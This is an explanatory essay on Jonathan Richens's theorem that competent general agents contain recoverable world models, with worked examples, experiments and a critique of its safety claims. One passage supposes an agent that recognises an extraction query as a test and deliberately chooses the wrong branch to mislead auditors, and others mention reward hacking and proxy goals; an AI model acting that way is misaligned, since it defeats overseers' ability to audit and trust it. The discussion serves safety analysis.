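# Jonathan Richens's case that world-model theorems matter for AI safety and interpretability

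## What the theorem proves about capable agents

Jonathan Richens is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, on the team that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He and several co-authors proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an outsider can compute this model from the agent's choices alone. He argues that this matters for safety because people could recover and examine what a capable system has learned about the world, even if nobody designed it to hold such a model.

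An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that books flights. A world model is anything that lets someone predict the results of those actions. Engineers build some agents around an explicit component for prediction, but they train many others only to act well, which leaves it unclear what those agents have learned about the world. If an outsider can recover a world model from an agent that was not built with one, the agent has an implicit world model. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent must have such a model.

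Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the result in *General agents need world models* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version with the complete proofs and a fourth author, Alexis Bellot. The theorem is narrower and more precise than the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, which condenses the claim to "no capability without understanding".

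### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem concerns an idealised environment called a controlled Markov process, which is the usual setting of reinforcement learning without the reward. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions available in each. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with transition probability p, which depends only on s and a and stays the same over time. The agent always sees which state it is in. It can also get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so nothing it does is irreversible. This last condition is standard in the mathematics, but it excludes the accidents that people worry about most.

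In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities, with a known limit on the error of each. Some researchers mean less by the term, and may use it for a representation of the current state alone, such as where the pieces stand on a board. One can chain the single-step estimates to simulate the environment over any number of steps.

Richens and colleagues express goals in linear temporal logic, a notation from computer science for statements about sequences of events. They use three time words. "Now" means that a condition must hold at the current step, "next" at the following step, and "eventually" at some point, however late. They combine goals in sequence or with "or", in which case achieving either is enough. A goal's depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals the agent must achieve to reach it.

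The paper's everyday example is a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a fixed sequence of actions, each of which must have the right outcome before the robot goes on. Alerting the engineer is a single "eventually" goal, which means the robot only has to do it at some point. Joining the two with "or" gives the robot's overall goal.

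The agent is a deterministic policy, a rule that always returns the same action when given the same history and goal. Its failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be perfect, but it assumes a regret bound, a guarantee that δ stays below a stated level for every goal up to depth n. This is a bound on worst-case regret, as Nayebi (2026) stresses in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, so an agent that fails completely on even one of these goals breaks it.

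If the robot is known to be competent, its choices are evidence about the odds it faces. Suppose the repair takes ten steps that each work nine times in ten, so the whole sequence has a 35% chance of working, and the robot has a 60% chance of finding an engineer. A robot that starts on the repair can succeed at most 35% of the time, while the best robot succeeds 60% of the time, a shortfall of about 42%. Now suppose an observer doesn't know these odds but knows that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.3. If the observer sees the robot start on the repair, they can conclude that the chances are not 35% for the repair and 60% for finding an engineer. The proof consists of many such inferences, with goals chosen so that each one narrows down a single transition probability.

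The example is less precise than the mathematics in one respect. If every state can be reached from every other and there is no deadline, a persistent robot is certain to find the engineer, so it never has a reason to touch the machine. In the formal setting, only "next" requirements carry a risk of failure, because an agent that keeps trying can always meet an "eventually" requirement.

### Extracting a transition probability

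One example of a transition is a sticky door opening when pushed, which happens with probability p. The extraction procedure lets an outsider estimate p without touching the door, by giving the agent goals and observing its first action toward each.

1. Fix a number of trials, m, and a threshold, k.
2. Offer the agent a goal with two branches. On one branch it must begin with action a, then push the closed door m times and have it open at most k times. On the other it must begin with a different action, b, then push the closed door m times and have it open more than k times.
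3. Note the first action, and ignore everything after it.
4. Raise k and ask again, until the agent opts for "at most k" for the first time.
5. Report (k − 1/2)/m as the estimate of p.

The agent's first action labels its choice by committing it to one branch and ruling out the other. The action otherwise hardly affects the agent's prospects, since the agent can reach the door from wherever the action takes it. Between trials, the agent only has to get back to the closed door eventually, so returning doesn't reduce its chance of success. The m pushes are independent and each has chance p of opening the door, so the number of openings follows a binomial distribution, like heads in m tosses of a biased coin. As k rises, the chance of "at most k" openings rises towards 1 and the chance of "more than k" falls towards 0. An optimal agent changes its choice where the two cross, at the median of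 the distribution, which lies within one of mp.

Richens and colleagues define sequences so that an agent fails the whole sequence if it reaches a sub-goal and then fails the "next" that follows. This matters because an agent that could go back and push again until the door opened would succeed with certainty for any p above zero, and its choices would carry no information about how large p is.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, observes that once an agent pursuing one of these goals has picked its branch, it can move at random and still do as well as any agent could, because it will eventually reach the door and push it. The agent only has to reason in the first step, when it judges which branch is more likely. The test goal is therefore close to a bet on p. This keeps the proof clean, but it also means that good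 results on ordinary long tasks do not by themselves show that an agent meets the guarantee on these unusual goals.

These goals are also large, although Richens and colleagues call them simple. The depth is n = 2m + 1, with one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each of the m trials. With 20 trials the depth is 41, and since the openings may come in any order, the two branches together cover 2²⁰ sequences, about a million. Cifuentes shows that goals made of two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks faster as depth grows.

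### A worked example

Let p be 0.3 and m be 20. The table gives the chances around the median, the choice an optimal agent makes, and the choice an agent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 may make.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Optimal agent | Agent with δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.762 | more than k | more than k |
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.584 | more than k | either |
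| 6 | 0.608 | 0.392 | at most k | at most k |
| 7 | 0.772 | 0.228 | at most k | at most k |

The optimal agent switches at k = 6, and the estimate is 5.5/20 = 0.275. The weaker agent, with a failure rate of 0.3, may take the worse branch if that branch's chance of success is at least 70% of the better one's. This is true at k = 5, where 0.416 is 71% of 0.584, but not at k = 4 or k = 6. So this agent switches at 5 or 6, and the outsider's estimate is 0.225 or 0.275. The failure rate therefore shifts the estimate by at most one step of k, or 0.05.

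Theorem 1 turns this into a general limit on the error, for any such environment and any agent that meets the guarantee:

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with n = 41, the limit on the error is about 0.10 if the agent is optimal and about 0.12 if δ is 0.3. The actual errors were 0.025 for the optimal agent and at most 0.075 for the weaker one. The limit is loose because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far a quantity is likely to stray from its average, whatever the shape of its distribution. The general limit is proved for the estimate k/m, and the half that the procedure subtracts changes the answer by 0.025 here. For near-optimal agents and very deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a better rate, with the error shrinking roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

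The limit is on absolute error, so it is weak for rare events. With 20 trials, an optimal agent immediately chooses "at most 0" whenever p is below about 0.034, so it makes the same choices for a one-in-a-hundred event as for a one-in-a-million event. Telling a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one takes 69 trials, which means a depth of 139. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth, or with some failure rate, need not have learned the improbable transitions at all.

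### Agents that fail often

A large n can make up for a high failure rate, which enters the formula only through the factor 1 − δ. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent could. With p at 0.5, holding the error to 0.05 requires 0.5/((n − 1) × 0.1) to be at most 0.0025, so the depth must be about 2,000, or 1,000 trials. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that achieves long-horizon goals must have learned a highly accurate model, even if it fails at most of them.

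In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at most 450 heads is below one in a thousand. An agent that chose "at most 450" over "more than 450" would be rejecting a near-certain success for a very unlikely one, which even a failure rate of 0.9 doesn't permit. With many trials, nearly every threshold gives the agent a similarly lopsided choice, which even a poor agent must get right.

But such an agent may not exist. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such a policy is not optimal, then for any fixed level below 1, its failure rate reaches that level on some deep enough goal. This is plausible because errors compound. If an agent, at one recurring step, picks an action 99% as likely to work as the best one, then on a goal that repeats the step 230 times without second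 chances, it succeeds less than a tenth as often as the best agent, and its failure rate is above 0.9.

Keeping δ at 0.9 while n grows therefore generally requires a succession of better agents, rather than a single mediocre agent whose world model can be recovered more and more precisely by setting it longer goals. However, the result of Lu and colleagues does not cover agents that remember their history, which Theorem 1 allows, and it does not rule out an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 2,000 in particular. The proof of Theorem 1 also requires the guarantee only for the few goals that the procedure poses. For those goals, wandering does no harm, and a failure rate of 0.9 is a much weaker requirement than it would be across all goals of that depth.

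The high-failure case also depends heavily on the agent being deterministic. Many real systems randomise, and language models usually sample their output. An agent that tosses a coin between the two branches succeeds half the time whatever k is, which is always at least half the best possible success rate. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5 on every test goal, even though it has no information about p. So Cifuentes, who extends the theorem to randomising agents, must require a failure rate below 0.5, which excludes the example with δ = 0.9. Cifuentes and Nayebi have also each extended results of this kind to environments the agent only partly observes, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open.

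### Agents with one-step goals

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for agents whose goals have depth 1. Richens and colleagues show with a second theorem that a better proof would not help. The theorem covers myopic agents, which are competent only at goals whose outcome their next action determines. Even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no bound on any single transition probability.

If all actions in each state of an environment have exactly the same effects, every action is equally good for every target, so any policy is optimal. The same policy is optimal whether the chance of reaching s′ is 0.01, 0.99 or any other value from 0 to 1, so nobody can work out that probability from the policy.

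Richens and colleagues infer that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a myopic policy. This is true of each probability on its own, but it would be too strong a claim about all of them together, because the policy still shows which action is best for each target. If an optimal myopic agent that wants the door open pushes it instead of pulling, pushing opens the door at least as often as pulling, which rules out many environments. But an observer can't tell whether pushing and pulling work 90% and 20% of the time or 2% and 1%.

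Nayebi, who proves a similar result, gives the example of a thermostat, which switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. This rule is enough for immediate control, so the thermostat doesn't need to predict how fast the room will warm.

A depth of 3 is enough to change this. At that depth, the test goal has a single trial and offers a choice between "the door opens" and "the door stays shut". An optimal agent's choice shows whether p is above or below one half. The agent has to compare the likelihood of a transition with a number, rather than just compare one action with another as in a one-step goal. With more trials, the numbers can be more finely spaced.

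### What the theorem leaves unproved

The procedure recovers a model of the real environment. That model need not match what the agent believes, if it believes anything. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own model, but only by replacing the assumption that the agent is competent with the assumption that it has a world model and acts nearly optimally according to that model.

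They also state that the theorem shows the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way, such as for planning. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. This is because the proof treats a policy as a mathematical function from histories and goals to actions, and nothing in the argument depends on how the agent computes that function. An enormous lookup table that gives a good first action for each test goal, and random actions after that, could be competent at all of those goals. The procedure would extract an accurate world model from the table, even though the table never predicted or planned anything.

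## Extracting a world model for interpretability and safety

People who want to check what an agent is about to do must be able to predict what its actions will lead to. In a complicated environment they may have no model that can do this. Richens and colleagues argue that they could get one from the agent itself, and their argument has four premises:

1. Many proposals for AI safety need an accurate predictive model. With one, people can check a plan before the agent carries it out, keep the agent safe while it explores, or define harm and deception precisely enough for the agent to take them into account.
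2. Model-free agents, which people train to act without an explicit component for prediction, may become capable in a domain before anyone can build a good model of that domain.
3. People can extract an accurate model from any agent that is capable enough.
4. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable and pursues longer goals. Worries such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what people wanted, grow under the same conditions.

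The poster for *General agents need world models* concludes that people can use the world model extracted from an agent to "verify its plans and behavior". The paper's lay summary describes the result as a way to "back out" a model of the agent and its environment, which people can use to debug the agent. This overstates the result, because the procedure recovers only a model of the environment.

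A very capable agent is hard to supervise partly because it knows things that its supervisors don't. If Richens's argument works, supervisors could also extract a better world model from a more capable agent.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents at each training size, on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, then used a simplified version of the extraction procedure. For a door that usually opens, the agent must choose between trying for a fixed number of openings in a row and trying for a growing number of failures in a row. The number of failures at which the agent switches gives the estimate of p, the chance that the door opens.

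| Training steps | Mean error at depth 10 | Mean error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

The errors fell with training at every depth. They also fell with depth, but hardly at all beyond depth 100. Extraction worked even though the agents at every training size failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's guarantee at any useful level.

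However, these agents were model-based. Each one built a model from its training steps and used it to calculate its choices. Although the procedure used only those choices, the experiment did not test extraction from a model-free agent, which is the case that matters for the safety argument.

This also explains why the agent's failures had so little effect on the accuracy of the extracted model. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.6, but an agent's model puts it at 0.65. The agent must choose between aiming for 100 openings in a row and aiming for k failures to open in a row. As k rises, it switches to the openings at k = 42, when it should wait until k = 56. At k = 42 its chance of success is about three millionths of the best agent's, so its failure rate is almost 1. But the switch at 42 gives an estimate of about 0.648, which is very close to the agent's 0.65 and only 0.05 from the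 true probability. On goals this deep, a small error in the model produces a very high failure rate, but the model can still be recovered almost exactly from the agent's choices.

The remaining errors at depth 600 are about as large as those one would expect in the agents' own models. With 500 training steps and 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about five times. If an outcome has probability 0.2, an estimate from five observations is off by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.03 for an estimate from 100 observations.

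### The true environment and the agent's beliefs

To recover the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues must replace the competence assumption. They instead assume that for every goal, the agent's chance of success *as calculated in its own model* falls short of the best chance in that model by at most the fraction δ. The error bound stays the same, but the error is now measured against the agent's model instead of the real environment.

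Suppose the sticky door opens 30% of the time, but an agent's model puts the probability at 60%. With 20 trials, the agent switches at k = 12 and the procedure returns 0.575, which is close to the agent's belief but far from the door's true rate. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether the estimate is also accurate for the door, because that depends on whether the agent is competent or merely consistent.

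The agents in the experiment fitted the altered assumption much better than the original one. They acted optimally according to their own models but sometimes failed completely in the real environment. The successful extraction is good evidence that people can infer a consistent agent's beliefs from its choices. It is weaker evidence that they can recover an accurate model of the environment from an agent that doesn't meet the guarantee, since the extracted models were accurate only because the agents' own models were.

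Checking whether a plan will cause an accident requires a model of the true probabilities, but predicting what an agent will do next, or finding out whether it expected the accident, requires a model of the agent's beliefs. The altered assumption presupposes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one.

### A test on model-free agents

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which Richens co-authored, provided a test on model-free agents. The method uses an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward from each action in each state. A Q-value should equal the reward on arriving in the next state plus the discounted value of being there. Q-learning, a standard way of training model-free agents, adjusts the Q-values until they fit the environment. The paper's method instead holds the Q-values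 fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until it fits them.

Q-values for a single goal are often not enough to extract a world model. In a maze, a Q-value shows whether a step brings the agent closer to its goal, but not which of several equally distant squares the step leads to. Each additional goal adds another distance, which narrows down the possible squares.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the researchers trained agents on only four goals, all of them fingertip positions. The extracted model had a normalised squared error of only 0.00012, even though the Q-values were far off, at 0.57. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These were close to optimal on goals that the original agent had never trained on, such as reaching a particular velocity. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's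 performance and its extracted model's error was −0.98. This supports the premise that accuracy grows with capability, though only for one simulated arm.

The method needs the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions, so it can't extract a world model from behaviour alone. It also doesn't cover partially observed environments or model-free agents that don't learn Q-values, such as most language models. Letcher and colleagues list auditing tools as future work.

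### Extraction compared with probes

Interpretability researchers more often look for world models inside the network. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen feature from the network's internal activations. In the classic case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations represented the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe, the simplest kind, could predict the board state from those activations.

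Extraction has some advantages over probing. It needs only the agent's choices, so it could work on a system whose developer keeps the weights private. It applies unchanged to every agent that meets the guarantee, while researchers may have to retrain a probe whenever the agent or the environment changes. It also recovers what each action leads to, whereas the Othello probes recovered only where the pieces stood. But probes can sometimes recover predictions too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes linear probes that use a robot-control model's activations to read the physical quantities that would result from a candidate sequence of actions.

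Another advantage of extraction, according to Richens and colleagues, is that it is unsupervised. A probe learns from labelled examples, which can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. Extraction avoids this problem because it involves no training. People must still list the states and write the goals in terms of them, much as the trainer of a probe must decide which features to look for.

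Probes are especially useful because they can find knowledge an agent fails to act on. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of walls towards a goal square. A probe recovered a coarse map from the model's activations, with about 70% to 75% of the squares right. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the recovered map. Some would match by chance, since two of the four possible moves can be optimal at once, but the result suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than bad planning, which would be hard to tell from the moves alone.

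Researchers often test whether a network uses what a probe has found by altering the activations to represent a different state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues argue that this risks circular reasoning, because requiring sensible behaviour after the change assumes that the agent performs well under interventions. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that such an agent must already have a causal world model.

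The charge doesn't apply to an intervention test, because the test checks for the sensible behaviour instead of assuming it, and it can fail. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer with activations from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place, the model's choices didn't change. They changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once. Richens and colleagues defend their assumption of competence by pointing out that people can measure competence. The same defence applies here, because people can also measure behaviour after an intervention.

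The charge is stronger when researchers do not count a failed test as evidence against the world model. Arghal and colleagues treat their result as a reason to look for better-placed interventions. That is sensible, but a search that ends only when an intervention works can never show that the world model is missing.

### Meeting the theorem's conditions

The guarantee holds only for competent agents, and it is hard to establish competence without already having the model one hopes to extract. Calculating an agent's failure rate requires the best possible success rate, which depends on the transition probabilities. Letting the agent carry out the test goals doesn't solve this, because watching it push a door hundreds of times would reveal how often the door opens, which is what the extraction was meant to find out. Lu and colleagues offer an algorithm that certifies an agent's model of one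 transition at a time, but it needs the true probability of that transition as an input. In an environment that people can't model, they would have to infer the agent's competence at the test goals from its success at other tasks.

People must also list the states in advance. Even the toy environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 20 trials for each, a binary search takes about five queries per combination, or 10,000 in all. An environment described by just 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable algorithms, but in the domains that motivate the argument, where people lack a good model, they may not know which states to list.

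The agent must then sincerely pursue artificial goals. The procedure records only its first action, so an agent that recognised the query as a test could choose the wrong branch and mislead the observer without penalty. The theorem would still hold, because such an agent is not competent at the goal it was given. But the observer could not detect the deception, and deceptive agents are the ones people would most want to audit.

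The theorem's weak limit on errors for rare events also matters for safety. Suppose that a certain movement of a robot injures someone once in a thousand times. For p = 0.001, a depth of 1,001 and an optimal agent, the permitted error is

√( 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0014

This is larger than p, so the theorem allows an estimate of zero. The procedure would in fact return zero, because there is a 61% chance of no injury in the goal's 500 trials and an optimal agent immediately bets on that outcome. But a robot that makes the movement 1,000 times has a 63% chance of injuring someone.

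Finally, people can't tell what an agent is trying to do from its model of the environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasises that an agent's safety depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, and extraction takes the goal as given. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley, one to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so there was almost nothing in them to show which agent had which goal. People could still use such a model to check a plan the agent had disclosed, but not to discover one it had kept hidden.

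### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's aim and has watched it act competently may be unable to predict what it will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such an observer can know. They make three main assumptions:

- The AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in its own world model. This is a causal model, with a rule for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved factors.
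- The AI is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment are correct.
- The observer sees the AI's decisions, the circumstances, the outcomes and the utility that the AI is maximising.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure, coded 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Doctors want to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Patients fall into five hidden types, each 20% of the population. The table shows which treatments work for each type in training, and which would work with the drug according to two possible world models.

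| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, so watching an AI in training can't show which one it has. With the drug, model 1 has B working for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while model 2 has A working for 80% and B for 40%. An AI with the first model would choose B, and an AI with the second would choose A.

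The models disagree only about patients whose blood pressure was never 1 in training. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was 1, B cured all and A cured half, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across the whole population. The other 60% could all respond only to A or all respond only to B. The AI could therefore value B over A by anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for ruling a decision out. When the AI has no other information about the individual patient, an observer can rule out A exactly when

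P(recovery with B and pressure 1) − P(recovery with A and pressure 1) > P(pressure not 1)

In the example, this would require 0.2 to be greater than 0.6. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was common in training. Watching an AI grounded in several environments narrows the range further. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer knows no more, the observer can't rule out any decision.

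Bellot and colleagues also ask what can be inferred from behaviour about fairness and harm. They call a decision fair, in the AI's own view, if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Fairness in this sense can't be determined from behaviour, because any record of behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness and a large gap. A decision is harmful if the person would have been better off under a different one, and behaviour narrows the amount of harm to a range. If two treatments each cure half of all patients, the share harmed by getting the first instead of the second could be anything from none to half. This matters for the safety argument because harm is one of the concepts that a predictive model was supposed to help define.

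These limits apply to extracted models too. Even perfect transition probabilities describe only what the agent's actions do in the current environment. If giving the second drug were one of those actions, extraction would cover its effects. But if someone else starts giving the drug, the environment has changed, and checking a plan against the old model may give the wrong answer.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the ranges. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, B's worst case against A falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. The AI may also be maximising a proxy, such as its own notion of health, instead of measured health. If the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the measurement does, B's worst case is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measurement, B's worst case is −1,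 the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about what it will choose.

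## The debate between model-free and model-based AI

Richens also uses the theorem to take a side in an older argument about whether an intelligent system needs a model of the world. Richens and colleagues trace the case against models to a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but Brooks had made it in 1990 in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. There he wrote that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail. In his view, a robot that senses the world often enough doesn't have to store a copy.

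Brooks built robots this way. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, and moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. Further layers of control made it wander and head for distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, followed moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Simple rules without any planning produced behaviour that looked goal-directed.

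The theorem doesn't contradict any of this. Avoiding an obstacle is close to a one-step goal, and myopic agents don't need a world model. Brooks's robots could also look again after every move, but that doesn't help with the theorem's test goals, because the agent's first action is a bet on how often the door will open, made before the agent has seen it move. So Richens and Brooks disagree only about agents that must choose well between long tasks without trying them first.

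Model-free agents have since become much more capable than Allen. The poster for *General agents need world models* lists PaLM-E, RT-2 and π0, large neural networks that control robots, as highly competent examples. According to the poster, the main attraction of doing without a model is that an accurate one can be prohibitively hard to learn in a complex environment.

### "No model-free path to AGI"

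Richens answers that the theorem makes this difficulty unavoidable. According to the poster, there is "no model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so researchers should concentrate on learning good world models. If an agent must learn a model anyway, researchers may as well work on that problem directly and get the other benefits of an explicit model, such as planning and learning from less data.

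In the blog post *No World Model, No General AI*, Suwandi (2025) agrees that the theorem rules out a model-free shortcut and calls the result a fundamental law governing all general agents. That claim is too strong, because the theorem covers only finite, unchanging environments in which every action is reversible.

Richens also derives a limit on capability from the theorem. If an agent that is competent at deep goals always has an accurate world model, nobody can reliably train such an agent in an environment whose transition probabilities are too hard to learn. Suppose the sticky door opens half the time, but the available data aren't enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1. An outsider could use an agent with failure rate δ at depth n to estimate the probability to within √(0.5/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). This error bound can't be less than 0.1, so (n − 1)(1 − δ) can be at most 50. An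 agent could therefore guarantee a failure rate of 0.2 only up to a depth of 63, and a failure rate of 0.5 only up to a depth of 101.

Randomness alone doesn't create this limit. A model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly accurate, and the failure rate only compares the agent with the best possible agent, which can't predict the coin either. The limit matters when the odds are hard to learn because there are too many states or too little data. Richens and colleagues accept that agents in such domains will have to keep learning as they act. An agent that needs to practise on the door before choosing doesn't meet the guarantee, so the theorem puts no limit on what it can eventually do, which leaves plenty of room for Brooks's approach.

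Richens and colleagues also use the theorem to explain emergent capabilities, which are abilities that large models have at tasks they weren't trained on. They suggest that training on simple tasks forces an agent to learn a world model, which it can then use for new tasks. The proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals, but the resulting transition probabilities are enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in that environment. They extend the idea to evolution. If animals had to get such choices right the first time, perhaps because a mistake would kill them, they would need world models. Abilities such as imagination could then have developed without any special pressure from social life or uncertain food supplies.

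This explanation is incomplete because an agent may contain enough information to solve a new task and still be unable to solve it. A lookup table of answers to the test goals contains a world model but has no answer for any other goal. Likewise, Letcher and colleagues trained good policies for new goals inside the model extracted from a Reacher agent, but the agent itself gained no new abilities.

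### What the theorem does and doesn't settle

The poster's conclusion depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: a competent agent's policy contains a world model, the agent plans with that model, and engineers should build agents around explicit world models. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem establishes only the first. The proof also does not compare ways of building agents.

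The paper was titled *General agents need world models* in June 2025, and the conference proceedings keep that title, but by August 2025 the fuller version was called *General agents contain world models*. "Contain" is closer to what the theorem proves, since "need" can suggest that the agent relies on the model to act.

An engineer could also reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the theorem, that explicit models are unnecessary. If model-free training can produce an agent that is competent at enough goals, that agent will contain an accurate world model even though no one set out to build one. Model-free and model-based agents end up with the same information, but they may need very different amounts of data and computing power to get it, and the theorem doesn't compare these requirements.

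The theorem's supporters have drawn both lessons. Lu and colleagues cite it as support for model-based architectures. Suwandi suggests that companies may already be building better world models simply by scaling up language models, but is also optimistic about explicit world models such as Genie 2, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments from single images.

Richens and colleagues have other reasons for preferring explicit models, including safety and interpretability, but these don't depend on the theorem. They also concede that deliberate planning isn't always necessary or even desirable, since people often handle new situations with quick rules of thumb. But they argue that even an agent that relies on such rules can generalise only as far as it can learn how the world works.

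The two approaches may be becoming less distinct. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that a policy predicts an action from a situation, while a world model predicts what follows from an action. One network can learn to do both, and recent "world-action models" for robots combine them. Zhu makes a weaker claim than Richens about ordinary policies, saying only that effective decisions *often* require an agent to capture relevant parts of its environment implicitly.

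### Planning inside a model-free agent

Researchers have to examine a model-free agent's internal workings to find out whether it plans, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour as planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The agent is a recurrent neural network with no explicit component for prediction. Agents of this type still behave as if they plan. They outperform MuZero, a well-known system that plans with a learned model, and they solve more puzzles when they get extra time to compute.

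The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used the network's activations did far better than probes that used only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples the agent dropped a blocked route and found another. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its routes became more accurate.

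Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. In 200 puzzles, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They altered the activations to represent that the agent would never step on the short path and would start along the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of similar size. Making the agent push a box the long way round worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

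This is good evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, although the evidence that it evaluates its plans comes mainly from individual examples. It also weakens the case for explicit models, since training an agent only to act was enough to produce planning. But it doesn't confirm the theorem, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban breaks that condition because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The probes also recovered only what the agent planned to do and where the boxes would go as a result, whereas a world model in the theorem's sense would cover every action. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether agents in general can learn to plan in environments in general.

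### Agents competent at fewer goals

Theorem 1 recovers the whole environment because it assumes the agent is competent at goals that test every transition. Few agents are that general. For example, a robot that never has to use the sticky door can do its job without knowing how often the door opens.

Richens has since co-authored a paper on agents like this. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, consider *affordances*, which are actions likely to have their intended result in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that an agent competent at tasks built from its affordances must have a partial world model, which covers only those actions. They also replace the guarantee for every goal with one for most goals. If the agent's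 chance of success falls short of the best agent's by more than ζ on at most a fraction q of tasks of depth n, then for any ε above zero

P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρⁿᵋ / (1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q))

With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, φ is about 0.055. The chance of an error above 0.105 is then at most 3%, and the chance of one above 0.155 is at most 0.05%.

Large errors are this unlikely only because the proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the tasks that matter here. An agent that overestimates how often a door opens will choose wrongly at every threshold between its estimate and the true figure, so its failures are correlated.

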